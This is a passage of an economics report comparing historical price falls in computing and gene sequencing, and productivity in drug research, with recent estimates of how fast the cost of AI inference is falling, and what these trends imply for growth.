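Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this path the productivity J-curve, after its shape. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, report that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the curve in data on firms that invested in information technology. The dip can last a long time if a firm lacks the right skills. Agrawal and his co-authors cite a study of electronic medical records in which hospitals with few health-technology workers nearby still had higher costs six years after adoption.

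Hidden investment can explain only a small part of the slow growth before 1919 and the surge that followed, although the pattern looks like a J-curve. To hold measured growth down by one percentage point a year for twenty years, hidden investment would have had to rise from zero to nearly a fifth of manufacturing output. That is far more than factories could plausibly have spent on reorganisation when most still ran on belts and shafts.

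## Computing since 1950: the largest price fall on record

Computers are the closest precedent for machine cognition, because arithmetic was mental work that people once did for wages. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares every machine with a person who, using pencil and paper, can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. A million seconds (278 hours) of this work cost $458 in 2006 prices. The same amount of calculation on a typical computer of 2000–06 cost about one seven-billionth of a dollar. By 2006, computing by machine was seven trillion times cheaper than computing by hand, and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

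No single test covers such different machines, so Nordhaus linked several into one index. He used addition speed for the early calculators, then a formula that combines speed and memory, and finally benchmarks that run real programs. As a check, a colleague timed an ordinary Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion by the index. The two figures are close, but the test covered only arithmetic, so it cannot confirm the index for other tasks.

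Progress before the Second World War was slow. A clerk with a 1909 Burroughs adding machine could do a sum in a minute and a half that took nine minutes by hand, and calculating with a typical machine of 1900–39 still cost about a fifth as much as calculating by hand. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four contests out of five. The price of computing began to fall steeply at about that time.

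*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the price record for two kinds of chip. These are the central processing unit (CPU), a computer's general-purpose processor, and the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once and so suits machine learning. Both studies report logarithmic rates, which this report converts into ordinary percentages.

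| Period | What became cheaper | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Computers | 36% |
| 1955–65 | Computers | 35% |
| 1965–75 | Computers | 30% |
| 1975–85 | Computers | 19% |
| 1985–95 | Computers | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 46% |
| 2000–05 | CPUs | 36% |
| 2005–15 | CPUs | 19% |
| 2015–22 | CPUs | 3% |
| 2006–15 | GPUs | 28% |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | 17% |

Nordhaus's rates compound to a fall of about 300 billion-fold in the price of computing from 1950 to 2006. Joining his series to the CPU series gives a fall of roughly 60 million-fold between 1975 and 2022, the same order of magnitude as the 100 million-fold in the first section. The other long-run series in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) mostly show computing becoming ten times cheaper about every five years since the 1940s.

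### Why the fall slowed

Until about 2004, engineers could put more transistors on a chip without making it use more power. After that, heat stopped them from raising clock speeds much further, so they put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that a program can split into parts. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost of running many jobs at once fell by around 10 percent a year, but the cost on one of the two benchmarks for single jobs rose by about 15 percent a year. Without that benchmark, the average fall for CPUs would be about 9 percent a year instead of 3.

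The price of work that moved to GPUs kept falling more quickly. Nobody knows what share of all computing runs on GPUs, so Coyle and Hampton try several shares and find that the combined price falls 4 to 17 percent a year after 2015.

These prices are for calculation, which few users want for its own sake. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. A free processor would have made the machine only 27 percent cheaper, and the owner would still have needed software and somebody to use it. This is one reason the official US price index for personal computers fell only about half as fast as Nordhaus's price of computer power. Nordhaus also thinks the official statisticians missed part of the improvement because they priced components and features rather than performance.

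### The Solow paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who pioneered growth accounting, remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in American business grew by only 1.4 percent a year between 1974 and 1990, and economists wondered why so much spending on computers had not made it grow faster.

Oliner and Sichel (1994) replied that the puzzle was "more apparent than real" because computers were still too small a part of the economy. Nordhaus makes a similar point about the whole postwar period. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000.

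To measure the contribution, economists need to know how much income computers earn, which firms do not record separately. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate it by assuming that every kind of capital earns the same return after costs:

computers' income = value of computers × (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price)

For a personal computer in 1997, the net return was 4 percent, depreciation 30 percent and the loss from falling prices 34 percent. A firm therefore had to earn 68 cents a year on each dollar's worth of computers, or it would have done better to invest in something else. Calculated this way, hardware's share of business income was 1.0 percent in 1974–90. Multiplying that share by the 31 percent annual growth in the quality-adjusted amount of hardware gives about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

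The price of computing fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, when hardware's contribution to growth was still small. Hardware added 0.24 percentage points a year in 1991–95, less than half its annual contribution over the next four years. A forecaster who looked only at the price would have expected the surge about a decade too early.

### The surge of the late 1990s

Growth in output per hour rose to nearly 2.7 percent a year in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel divide computing's contribution into two parts. Firms that use computers produce more because each worker has more equipment. Firms that make computers produce more from the same labour and capital, which counts as TFP growth. The figures in the table are in percentage points a year.

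| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using computer hardware | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Using software and communications equipment | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Making computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Everything else | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

Using and making information technology (IT) account for about two-thirds of the acceleration between the last two periods. The figures for making IT come directly from applying Hulten's theorem. Semiconductor sales were equal to 0.9 percent of business output in 1996–99, and the industry's TFP rose by an estimated 45 percent a year, so chips added about 0.4 percentage points to growth. Computer makers bought about 60 percent of those chips. Oliner and Sichel had to infer the 45 percent from falling chip prices, which would overstate productivity growth if weak demand had pushed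 prices down. They note that profit margins at Intel, the largest chip maker, rose in those years, which makes weak demand less likely.

The cost-share rule gives nearly the same answer as the published accounts for hardware use. Hardware received 1.8 percent of business income in 1996–99. Multiplying that share by the 34 percent yearly fall in the price of personal computers gives 0.61 percentage points, and the published contribution to output growth is 0.62. The match is partly luck, because the 34 percent is for one year and one kind of machine. But the two methods should roughly agree, because the published figure multiplies the same share by growth in the *quantity* of hardware, which was 36 percent a year. When an input's share of income changes slowly, its quantity rises about as fast as its price falls.

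The rule gives about 1.1 points instead if we use Nordhaus's rate of price decline for 1995–2006. That is probably too high, because it assumes that buyers value only a computer's speed. Still, it shows that faulty price indexes could leave out as much as half a percentage point of growth a year, far more than they could for light.

Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated a smaller contribution from hardware use, 0.17 points a year in 1974–95 and 0.36 in 1996–98. The difference arises mainly because they count the services of houses and consumer durables as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total, and because they assume that new equipment takes a year to become productive. They still found that both making and using IT mattered, and *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* describes this as an emerging consensus.

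Robert Gordon was more sceptical. He first attributed the whole improvement in the underlying trend to the making of computers, and any improvement beyond that trend to a booming economy, though revised data later left some room for other causes. Michael Kiley estimated that computers had reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the 1970s, because installing them disrupted firms so much. Oliner and Sichel object that the costs of training and support drop sharply in Kiley's model once the investment boom ends, when in practice mature systems also need a lot of support. Their criticism seems fair, and it suggests that computers are expensive to use well at any stage.

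The internet itself still had little economic effect in 1999. Oliner and Sichel took a high estimate of that year's online sales, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved a tenth of the cost. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output.

The yearly figures for 1974–99 add up to a gain in business output of about 9 percent from the use of hardware, and about 17 percent from the use of all IT. Cheaper light, by comparison, raised British incomes by about 12 percent over 200 years. Computing was therefore unusually important for a single input, but it accounted for less than a fifth of the growth in business output over those 26 years. The computing figures, like those for steam, include the return on money that firms could have invested elsewhere.

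### Cheaper computing and slower growth

The surge ended in about 2004. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates that output per hour grew by just over 1.5 percent a year from 2004 to 2012. Making and using IT contributed 0.64 percentage points of that, slightly less than before the surge.

Computing was still getting much cheaper when productivity growth slowed. Coyle and Hampton argue that the fall in computing prices slowed only in the mid-2010s, a decade too late to explain the productivity slowdown. Their own estimates make the timing less clear, because the yearly fall in the cost of CPU computation nearly halved after 2005. But even a fall of 19 percent a year cuts the cost to about an eighth in a decade. Byrne and his co-authors also found evidence that official indexes had missed much of the fall in chip prices. If expensive computing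 had been the main thing holding the economy back, price falls of that size should have kept helping it.

Part of the decline in IT's contribution occurred because manufacturers moved production abroad. By 2012, the share of American business output that came from making computers, communications equipment and chips had fallen by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. American firms could still buy cheap machines, but more of the productivity growth from making them counted in other countries' statistics.

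Perhaps the benefits were only delayed. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on the study by Byrne and his co-authors, points out that productivity growth also slowed partway through electrification and then sped up again. Firms may have been making hidden investments of the kind behind the productivity J-curve. But Coyle and Hampton were still trying to explain the slowdown ten years later, so the delay would have to be long.

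### The share of income paid to computers

Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0 percent. Computing was getting cheaper as the share fell, which they take as a sign that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one. Their chart covers "IT", and its figure is more than twice Oliner and Sichel's for hardware, so the share must include more than computers.

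The direction supports their reading, but the size of the fall does not by itself point to a σ anywhere near the 0.3 they use. In the CES formula from the first section, an input's share relative to the share of everything else changes in proportion to p^(1−σ), where p is its new price relative to the old. Rearranging gives

σ = 1 − ln(old relative share ÷ new relative share) ÷ ln(fold fall in price)

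CPU computation became about 93 times cheaper from 2000 to 2022, so a fall in the share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent implies a σ of 0.92. Software and communications equipment probably became cheaper more slowly than CPUs, but even if the whole bundle became only ten times cheaper, σ would be 0.84. The same method gives about 1.05 for the late 1990s, when the share was rising. If σ had been 0.3 and nothing else had changed, the share would have dropped to about 0.2 percent with a 93-fold fall in price, or 0.9 percent with a tenfold fall.

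Jones and Tonetti can explain this. Their σ of 0.3 applies to a fixed set of tasks, and computers kept taking over new ones, which raised spending on computers. That is plausible, but it means a share that has stayed within about a point and a half for decades is consistent with both a σ just below one and a much lower σ offset by a steady supply of new uses. The share is therefore weak evidence about σ, especially when the price has changed so much for reasons that affect different parts of IT differently.

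The share is also an estimate based on assumptions like Oliner and Sichel's. If the price of a personal computer fell by 10 percent a year instead of 34, the return a firm needs would drop from 68 to 44 percent, and the estimated income from the same value of computers would fall by about a third. The effect would fade as firms accumulated computers that lost value more slowly. Some of the decline in the share after 2000 could therefore reflect slower price falls, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

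Poor measurement of quality has little direct effect on the share, which is a ratio of two sums of money. But if the true price of IT fell faster than the price indexes show, the same change in the share implies a σ even closer to one.

Some income from computing may also be recorded under other headings. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, but a search company or cloud provider with few rivals can earn much more than the normal return on its machines, and the accounts record the extra as income from profits, brands or other capital. Coyle and Hampton describe a similar difficulty in telecommunications. The price of sending a byte in Britain fell by about 90 percent in the decade after 2010, but most of the value to users came from what they could do with the connection. If profits of this kind grew after 2000, computing became more important than its falling share suggests.

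Many digital services are free, so most of their value to users never enters GDP. This is a good reason to think living standards rose faster than the statistics show, but it is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown in productivity growth, which was about one percentage point a year lower in 2004–12 than in the late 1990s. To account for that gap, the unmeasured benefits would have had to grow by about 8 percent of business output over those eight years, on top of any growth that was already going unmeasured. The entire IT-producing sector has always been less than 7 percent of business output.

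Even with these objections, it is hard to believe that σ was well above one after 2000. If it had been, the biggest price fall on record would have led computing to take over a large part of the economy, as in the right-hand column of the first section's table, but nothing like that happened.

### What cheap computing still needed

By 2005 American workers had about a trillion units of computing power for each hour they worked, up from about one unit in the mid-twentieth century. Output per worker did not rise a trillionfold, and Nordhaus suggests that the value of an extra calculation fell about as fast as its cost.

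Software was among the things that stayed scarce. From 1996 to 1999, firms' stock of software grew by 13 percent a year and their stock of hardware by 36 percent, but software already received a larger share of income, 2.4 percent against 1.8 percent for hardware. People had to write software, and their productivity rose far more slowly than that of chips. Newer programs also tend to need more computing power, which uses up some of the gain from faster machines.

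Firms also needed people who could run the systems and managers who could reorganise work around them. Coyle and Hampton cite evidence that only a minority of firms manage to adopt digital technology and use it to raise productivity. They conclude that computing power does not limit growth, and that organisation and skills are more likely obstacles. They reach this conclusion mostly by elimination, since they measure the price of computing and not the quality of management. But it fits the evidence from electrified factories, where the mills that reorganised most seem to have gained most.

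Finally, somebody had to decide what to compute. Suppose an analyst paid $50 an hour spends ten hours on a sales forecast and uses $5 of computing. Free computing would make the forecast only 1 percent cheaper, because most of the cost is her time choosing the data, setting up the model and judging whether the answer makes sense. She might run many more versions of the model, but she would still have to read the results.

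Machine cognition could do much of the analyst's own work, including writing the software. The weak links that limited the gains from cheap computing were largely mental tasks that only people could do at the time. Estimates of σ from that period may therefore be too low once machines can do those tasks. The estimates are more likely to hold where the remaining obstacles are physical work, a firm's organisation or the need for a person to take responsibility for a decision.

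## Gene sequencing and drug discovery: cheap inputs to research

Arguments for explosive growth usually depend on research, because a cheap input to research might keep raising output by generating new ideas. Biologists already have such an input in gene sequencing. From 2007 to 2011 the cost of reading a human genome fell by about 82 percent a year, compared with 52 percent a year for computing in the decade when its price fell fastest. Drug companies also gained cheaper chemistry and faster ways to test molecules. Yet by 2010 they spent about a hundred times as much on research per new drug as in 1950, adjusted for inflation.

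### The price of a genome

A human genome is about three billion letters of DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked what its sequencing centres spent on reading DNA, including staff, chemicals, overheads and a share of the cost of the machines. From this it calculated the cost of sequencing a whole genome.

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
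| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million |
| October 2008 | $343,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 |
| January 2015 | $4,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,200 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 13-fold in the first six years, 920-fold in the next four and 14-fold in the following ten and a half, or about 170,000-fold in total. If it had halved every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, a genome would have cost about $74,000 in 2022. Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* reports that the sequencing company Illumina reached $200 per genome in 2023.

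The break in 2008 came when the centres replaced machines that read stretches of 500 to 600 letters. The new ones read only 75 to 150 letters at a time, but read vast numbers of fragments at once. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so the centres had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six. The cost of reading a letter therefore fell five times as much as the cost of a genome.

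The series leaves out the cost of working out what a genome means, which is usually what a doctor or drug company wants to know. Since 2008 it has also assumed that a finished human genome is available as a guide. The Human Genome Project, which produced the first one, cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Advertised prices cover even less. The "$1,000 genome" covers only the cost of the chemicals, according to Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*.

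Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the National Human Genome Research Institute cut its sequencing budget from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, while its centres' yearly output rose roughly 100,000-fold. For this funder, reading DNA was no longer the expensive part of the work. Total spending on sequencing may well have grown, though, because many other laboratories took it up in those years.

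### Eroom's law

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors counted the new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for each billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards.

Over the same period, the inputs to research had improved. By the end of the 1990s, a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as two decades earlier. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s.

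Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new song would struggle to sell if everyone could play the Beatles for free and never tired of them. Old drugs likewise stay effective after their patents expire, and they become very cheap. Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that unbranded versions often settle at a tenth of the original price. Their share of US prescriptions has risen from about a third in 1994 to over 90 percent.

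The second cause is caution. Regulators ask for more evidence after a drug harms people and seldom relax the rules later. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s also experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today but may have been very productive.

Third, companies tended to keep spending more on research staff and projects, whether or not this helped, because the first firm to sell a new kind of drug could earn a great deal.

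The last cause is a preference for brute force. Companies used to test fewer substances, in animals and patients, but moved to screening huge collections of molecules against single proteins. Each step became more efficient, but a molecule's effect on an isolated protein may be a poor guide to whether it will work in a sick person.

Most people would probably have guessed a different cause, that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Scannell has criticized this idea because it can be circular, since people tend to judge how easy the remaining discoveries are by how productive research is.

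Some of the hundredfold decline is therefore weak evidence about the effect of cheap inputs. A new antibiotic that matched one from 1960 might be as hard to discover today as it was then, but few companies would bother to develop it. Scannell notes that researchers have never properly ranked the causes. The measure is also crude, because it counts a trivial improvement and a cure as one drug each.

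### Better tests or more candidates

Drug researchers cannot try every molecule in patients, so they rely on cheaper tests in cells, animals or computers. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that the quality of these tests matters much more than their speed. They measure quality as predictive validity, which is high if a test ranks candidates in nearly the same order as results in patients would. It is expressed as a correlation, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

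Suppose a company tests 10,000 molecules and picks the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner will typically score about 3.85 standard deviations above the average. Some of that score reflects quirks of the test. If benefits to patients follow a bell curve too, then on average

benefit to patients = correlation × score on the test

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected benefit is 1.93. If the correlation drops to 0.4, it falls to 1.54. To get back to 1.93 with the weaker test, the company needs a winner that scores 4.81, and it would have to test about 800,000 molecules to find one. A loss of 0.1 in the correlation has cancelled an 80-fold increase in testing.

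The same formula gives these expected benefits for the best-scoring molecule:

| Correlation | 100 tested | 10,000 tested | 1 million tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Testing 100 molecules with a correlation of 0.9 between test scores and actual effectiveness is almost as good as testing a million with a correlation of 0.5. Testing more molecules helps so little because the top score rises very slowly with the number tested.

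Scannell and Bosley reach a similar conclusion in their own calculations of how many chosen candidates succeed. They also consider tests in series, assuming that a tenth of all candidates would work in patients. With one test at a correlation of 0.9, researchers screen 14 candidates for each good one they find. With three successive tests at 0.6, they screen 70, and a larger share of the candidates they choose fail.

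They suspect that predictive validity has fallen because companies stop using good tests once those tests have produced good drugs. Animal tests for antibiotics and blood-pressure medicines worked well, so companies found good drugs, which became cheap competitors to new ones once their patents expired. Research then moved to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancer, where the tests are poor. Companies also have little reason to improve these tests. A patent protects a new molecule, but once a trial in patients has confirmed what a better test revealed about a disease, rivals can use that knowledge for free.

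The arithmetic is convincing, but the claim that predictive validity has fallen since 1950 is still a conjecture. Nobody has a data series that shows the decline. To measure predictive validity properly, researchers would have to give patients many drug candidates, including the bad ones.

### Drug approvals since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year and has since roughly doubled that number. Approvals per dollar have also risen, though Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall. Each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

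Cheap gene sequencing is probably part of the reason. When a fault in a single gene causes a disease, sequencing can identify the patients who have the fault, and researchers can design laboratory tests around it. Such tests predict results in patients fairly well. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes usually play a smaller part. This pattern fits Scannell and Bosley's argument, since cheap sequencing seems to have helped most where it improved prediction.

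### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, on which the agency should decide in early 2027. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

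A new drug has to pass three phases of trials. The tracker gives these figures from the FDA:

| Phase | Main question | People | Duration | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

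*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1 but might not keep that advantage in later phases. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a review in a leading journal that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to the review, AI has become good at identifying candidates, but these still stall in Phase 2, as conventional drugs do.

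Raising the Phase 1 pass rate would help much less than raising the Phase 2 pass rate. A drug's chance of getting through all three phases is the product of their pass rates, or about 6 percent. If AI made every drug pass Phase 1, that chance would rise to only 9 percent. Doubling the Phase 2 pass rate would raise it to about 13 percent.

It is too early to judge current AI systems by these results, because a drug in Phase 3 today was designed years ago, when AI was far weaker. But that delay also limits how fast cheap cognition can produce medicines. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Trials then took most of the year, even with government money, urgent public demand and many infections to learn from. A cancer drug may need years of follow-up to show that patients live longer.

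AI could still save a lot of money without making any single trial shorter. Failed drugs account for most of the cost of drug research, so better predictions of which drugs will fail would let companies avoid many expensive trials. Scannell doubts that AI can provide such predictions soon, because the biological data available for training are poor and better data are slow and costly to collect. His objection applies more to AI that learns from existing data than to AI that can help design better experiments, though someone would still have to run those experiments.

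### What cheap biology made possible

Drug approvals measure only part of what biologists gained from cheaper sequencing. When a genome cost $95 million, researchers could not afford to compare thousands of patients. NHGRI's centres shifted from sequencing species such as the chicken and the honeybee to studying cancer, which made up about three-quarters of their output at the end of 2009. By the late 2010s, they were planning studies of common diseases with tens or hundreds of thousands of samples. Doctors can now compare a tumour's DNA with the patient's healthy DNA to look for the mutations that drive the cancer.

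Sequencing also opened up fields that had barely existed. Researchers published a draft of the Neanderthal genome in 2010, and ancient DNA has since changed what historians know about early migrations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories used sequencing to track new variants as they spread. The cost-share rule misses new uses like these.

AI has already removed one bottleneck. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which molecules can attach to it. Working out one structure in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted many structures from the protein's sequence alone, often about as accurately as experiments could. This saves structural biologists much work and helps chemists design molecules that fit a target. But knowing a protein's structure does not establish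 whether blocking it will help a patient, which is where most drug candidates fail.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Drug research may be an extreme case of a more general pattern. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For computer chips, the growth rate has stayed at about 35 percent a year, according to the economist Matt Clancy's account of the research. Keeping it there takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, the amount each researcher contributes to the growth rate, halved about every ten years over roughly four decades.

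Bloom and his co-authors also find falling productivity in farming and health research. For health, they compare the years of life saved with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, as another essay in the OECD collection explains. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Böing and Hünermund, 2020) finds a similar decline among firms in China and Germany.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A 35 percent improvement in a modern chip adds far more transistors than the same improvement did in 1971, so each researcher now achieves much more in absolute terms. But growth in living standards is also measured in percentages, so percentages are the right measure for forecasting it. Eroom's law describes a decline even in absolute terms, because the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell.

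If research productivity keeps halving every ten years, a thousandfold increase in researchers would offset about a century of decline. Machine cognition might supply that increase far sooner than universities could. But the offset would be that large only if the extra researchers could do every part of the work. In mathematics they nearly can, since a computer can check a proof, and AI has already solved famous open problems. A thousand times as many drug designers would still have to wait for clinical trials that draw on the same pool of patients, and researchers working on AI may have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

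## The falling price of machine cognition

AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. People buy tokens to get finished work, such as a program that runs or a report without mistakes, much as they buy kilowatt-hours to get light. Nobody has a long price series for finished work, so researchers have mostly measured what it costs to reach a given score on a test. Estimates vary widely with the measure used, from one recent finding that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year to another that it has stopped getting cheaper.

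### The price of a test score

According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), tokens became about 600 times cheaper between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. But a token from a better model is worth more, so most researchers hold performance constant when they measure price changes.

In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of matching a given score had fallen on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and science. For each score that had once been a record, it found the cheapest model that could match it at each later date and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per token. GPT-4, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 could beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of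 PhD-level science questions, for 12 cents per million tokens. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, and the fitted line, which also uses the models in between, gives 40-fold. Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

That analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and so use far more tokens per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of tokens at the time. For April 2024 to November 2025 they estimated

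log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × log-odds of the score + c × time

where c gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. They kept only models that were better or cheaper than anything before them, because a sensible buyer would ignore the rest. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On a test made from real software bugs the estimate is 4.7-fold, but it uses only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

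The newest estimate falls between those of the two studies. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that prices have fallen 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games since 2023. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives a more extreme case. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question.

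The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

### Where the savings come from

Better chips account for only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much work per dollar as the company's 2016 P100, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year.

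Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year, or about 3.2 after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

Developers achieve some of that saving by spending more on training. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, or train it for longer than its size would normally justify, to make it cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computing in training cuts the cost of each use roughly tenfold. Token prices may not cover this extra training, much as the price of sequencing a genome leaves out the cost of the Human Genome Project.

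Some of the fall in price may also be a subsidy from investors. Nils Lehr raised this possibility in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, pointing out that AI companies have been making large losses. Epoch AI found no clear evidence in 2025 that shrinking profit margins explained the price drops, but it did not model margins. A subsidy would matter for growth, because a price cut that investors pay for doesn't save society any resources.

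### Why the best models cost more to run

The price of a given capability can fall while the price of the best available answer rises. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for one cent. A year later, a smaller model gives an equally good answer for a tenth of a cent. The best new model still costs $10 per million tokens but uses 30,000 tokens to reason through the question, so its answer costs 30 cents.

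Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The range is rough because they had only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one model on a set of visual puzzles. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a coding task on which a model worked alone for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600 for one attempt.

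Higher spending also explains part of the progress in test scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software tests.

New models sometimes take less time per task. OpenAI reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra finished tasks on a desktop computer in about 40 minutes each, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and got more of them right. But buyers can struggle to tell which model is cheaper. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two published cost comparisons that contradict each other, because the cost of a task depends on the wording of the request, how long the model reasons and the software around it.

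### Compared with light and computing

Government statisticians would measure the price of AI by following the same model over time, which misses gains from better models. Using about 21,000 posted prices, Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices for the same model fell by about 10 percent a year (0.10 log points) over 2025 and 2026. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, he finds a fall of about 52 percent a year (0.73 log points). Nordhaus found the same kind of error in price indexes that tracked kilowatt-hours and missed better lamps.

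The table puts the AI estimates beside the earlier cases.

| What became cheaper | Average fall per year | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Light in Britain, 1800–2000 | 4% | 57 years |
| Computing, 1950–2006 | 38% | 5 years |
| Computing, 1985–95 | 52% | 3 years |
| Human genomes, 2007–11 | 82% | 16 months |
| AI, same model (Zhu) | 10% | 23 years |
| AI, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 52% | 3 years |
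| AI, fixed test score, 2024–25 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80–90% | 12–17 months |
| AI, fixed test score, since 2023 (Roodman) | 92% | 11 months |

On the last measure, AI is getting cheaper faster than anything else in the table, but it has not been doing so for long. Roodman's figures cover only about three years, and at 13-fold a year it would take about ten to match the 300-billion-fold fall in the price of computing between 1950 and 2006.

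Zhu estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell no faster than computing prices did in their best decade. The other studies probably found faster falls partly because they follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while he covers the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the fall they measured on GPQA Diamond was 3.8-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold. Businesses often stay with a model that works, so the lowest price on offer probably falls faster than the price they pay.

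Quality is also much harder to measure for AI than for light, because a model can score well on a benchmark if its developers trained it on similar questions, or even the same ones. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks most likely to have this problem, the ranking of models hardly changed, but his index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the quality-adjusted decline. These rates may therefore not be accurate even to within a factor of two.

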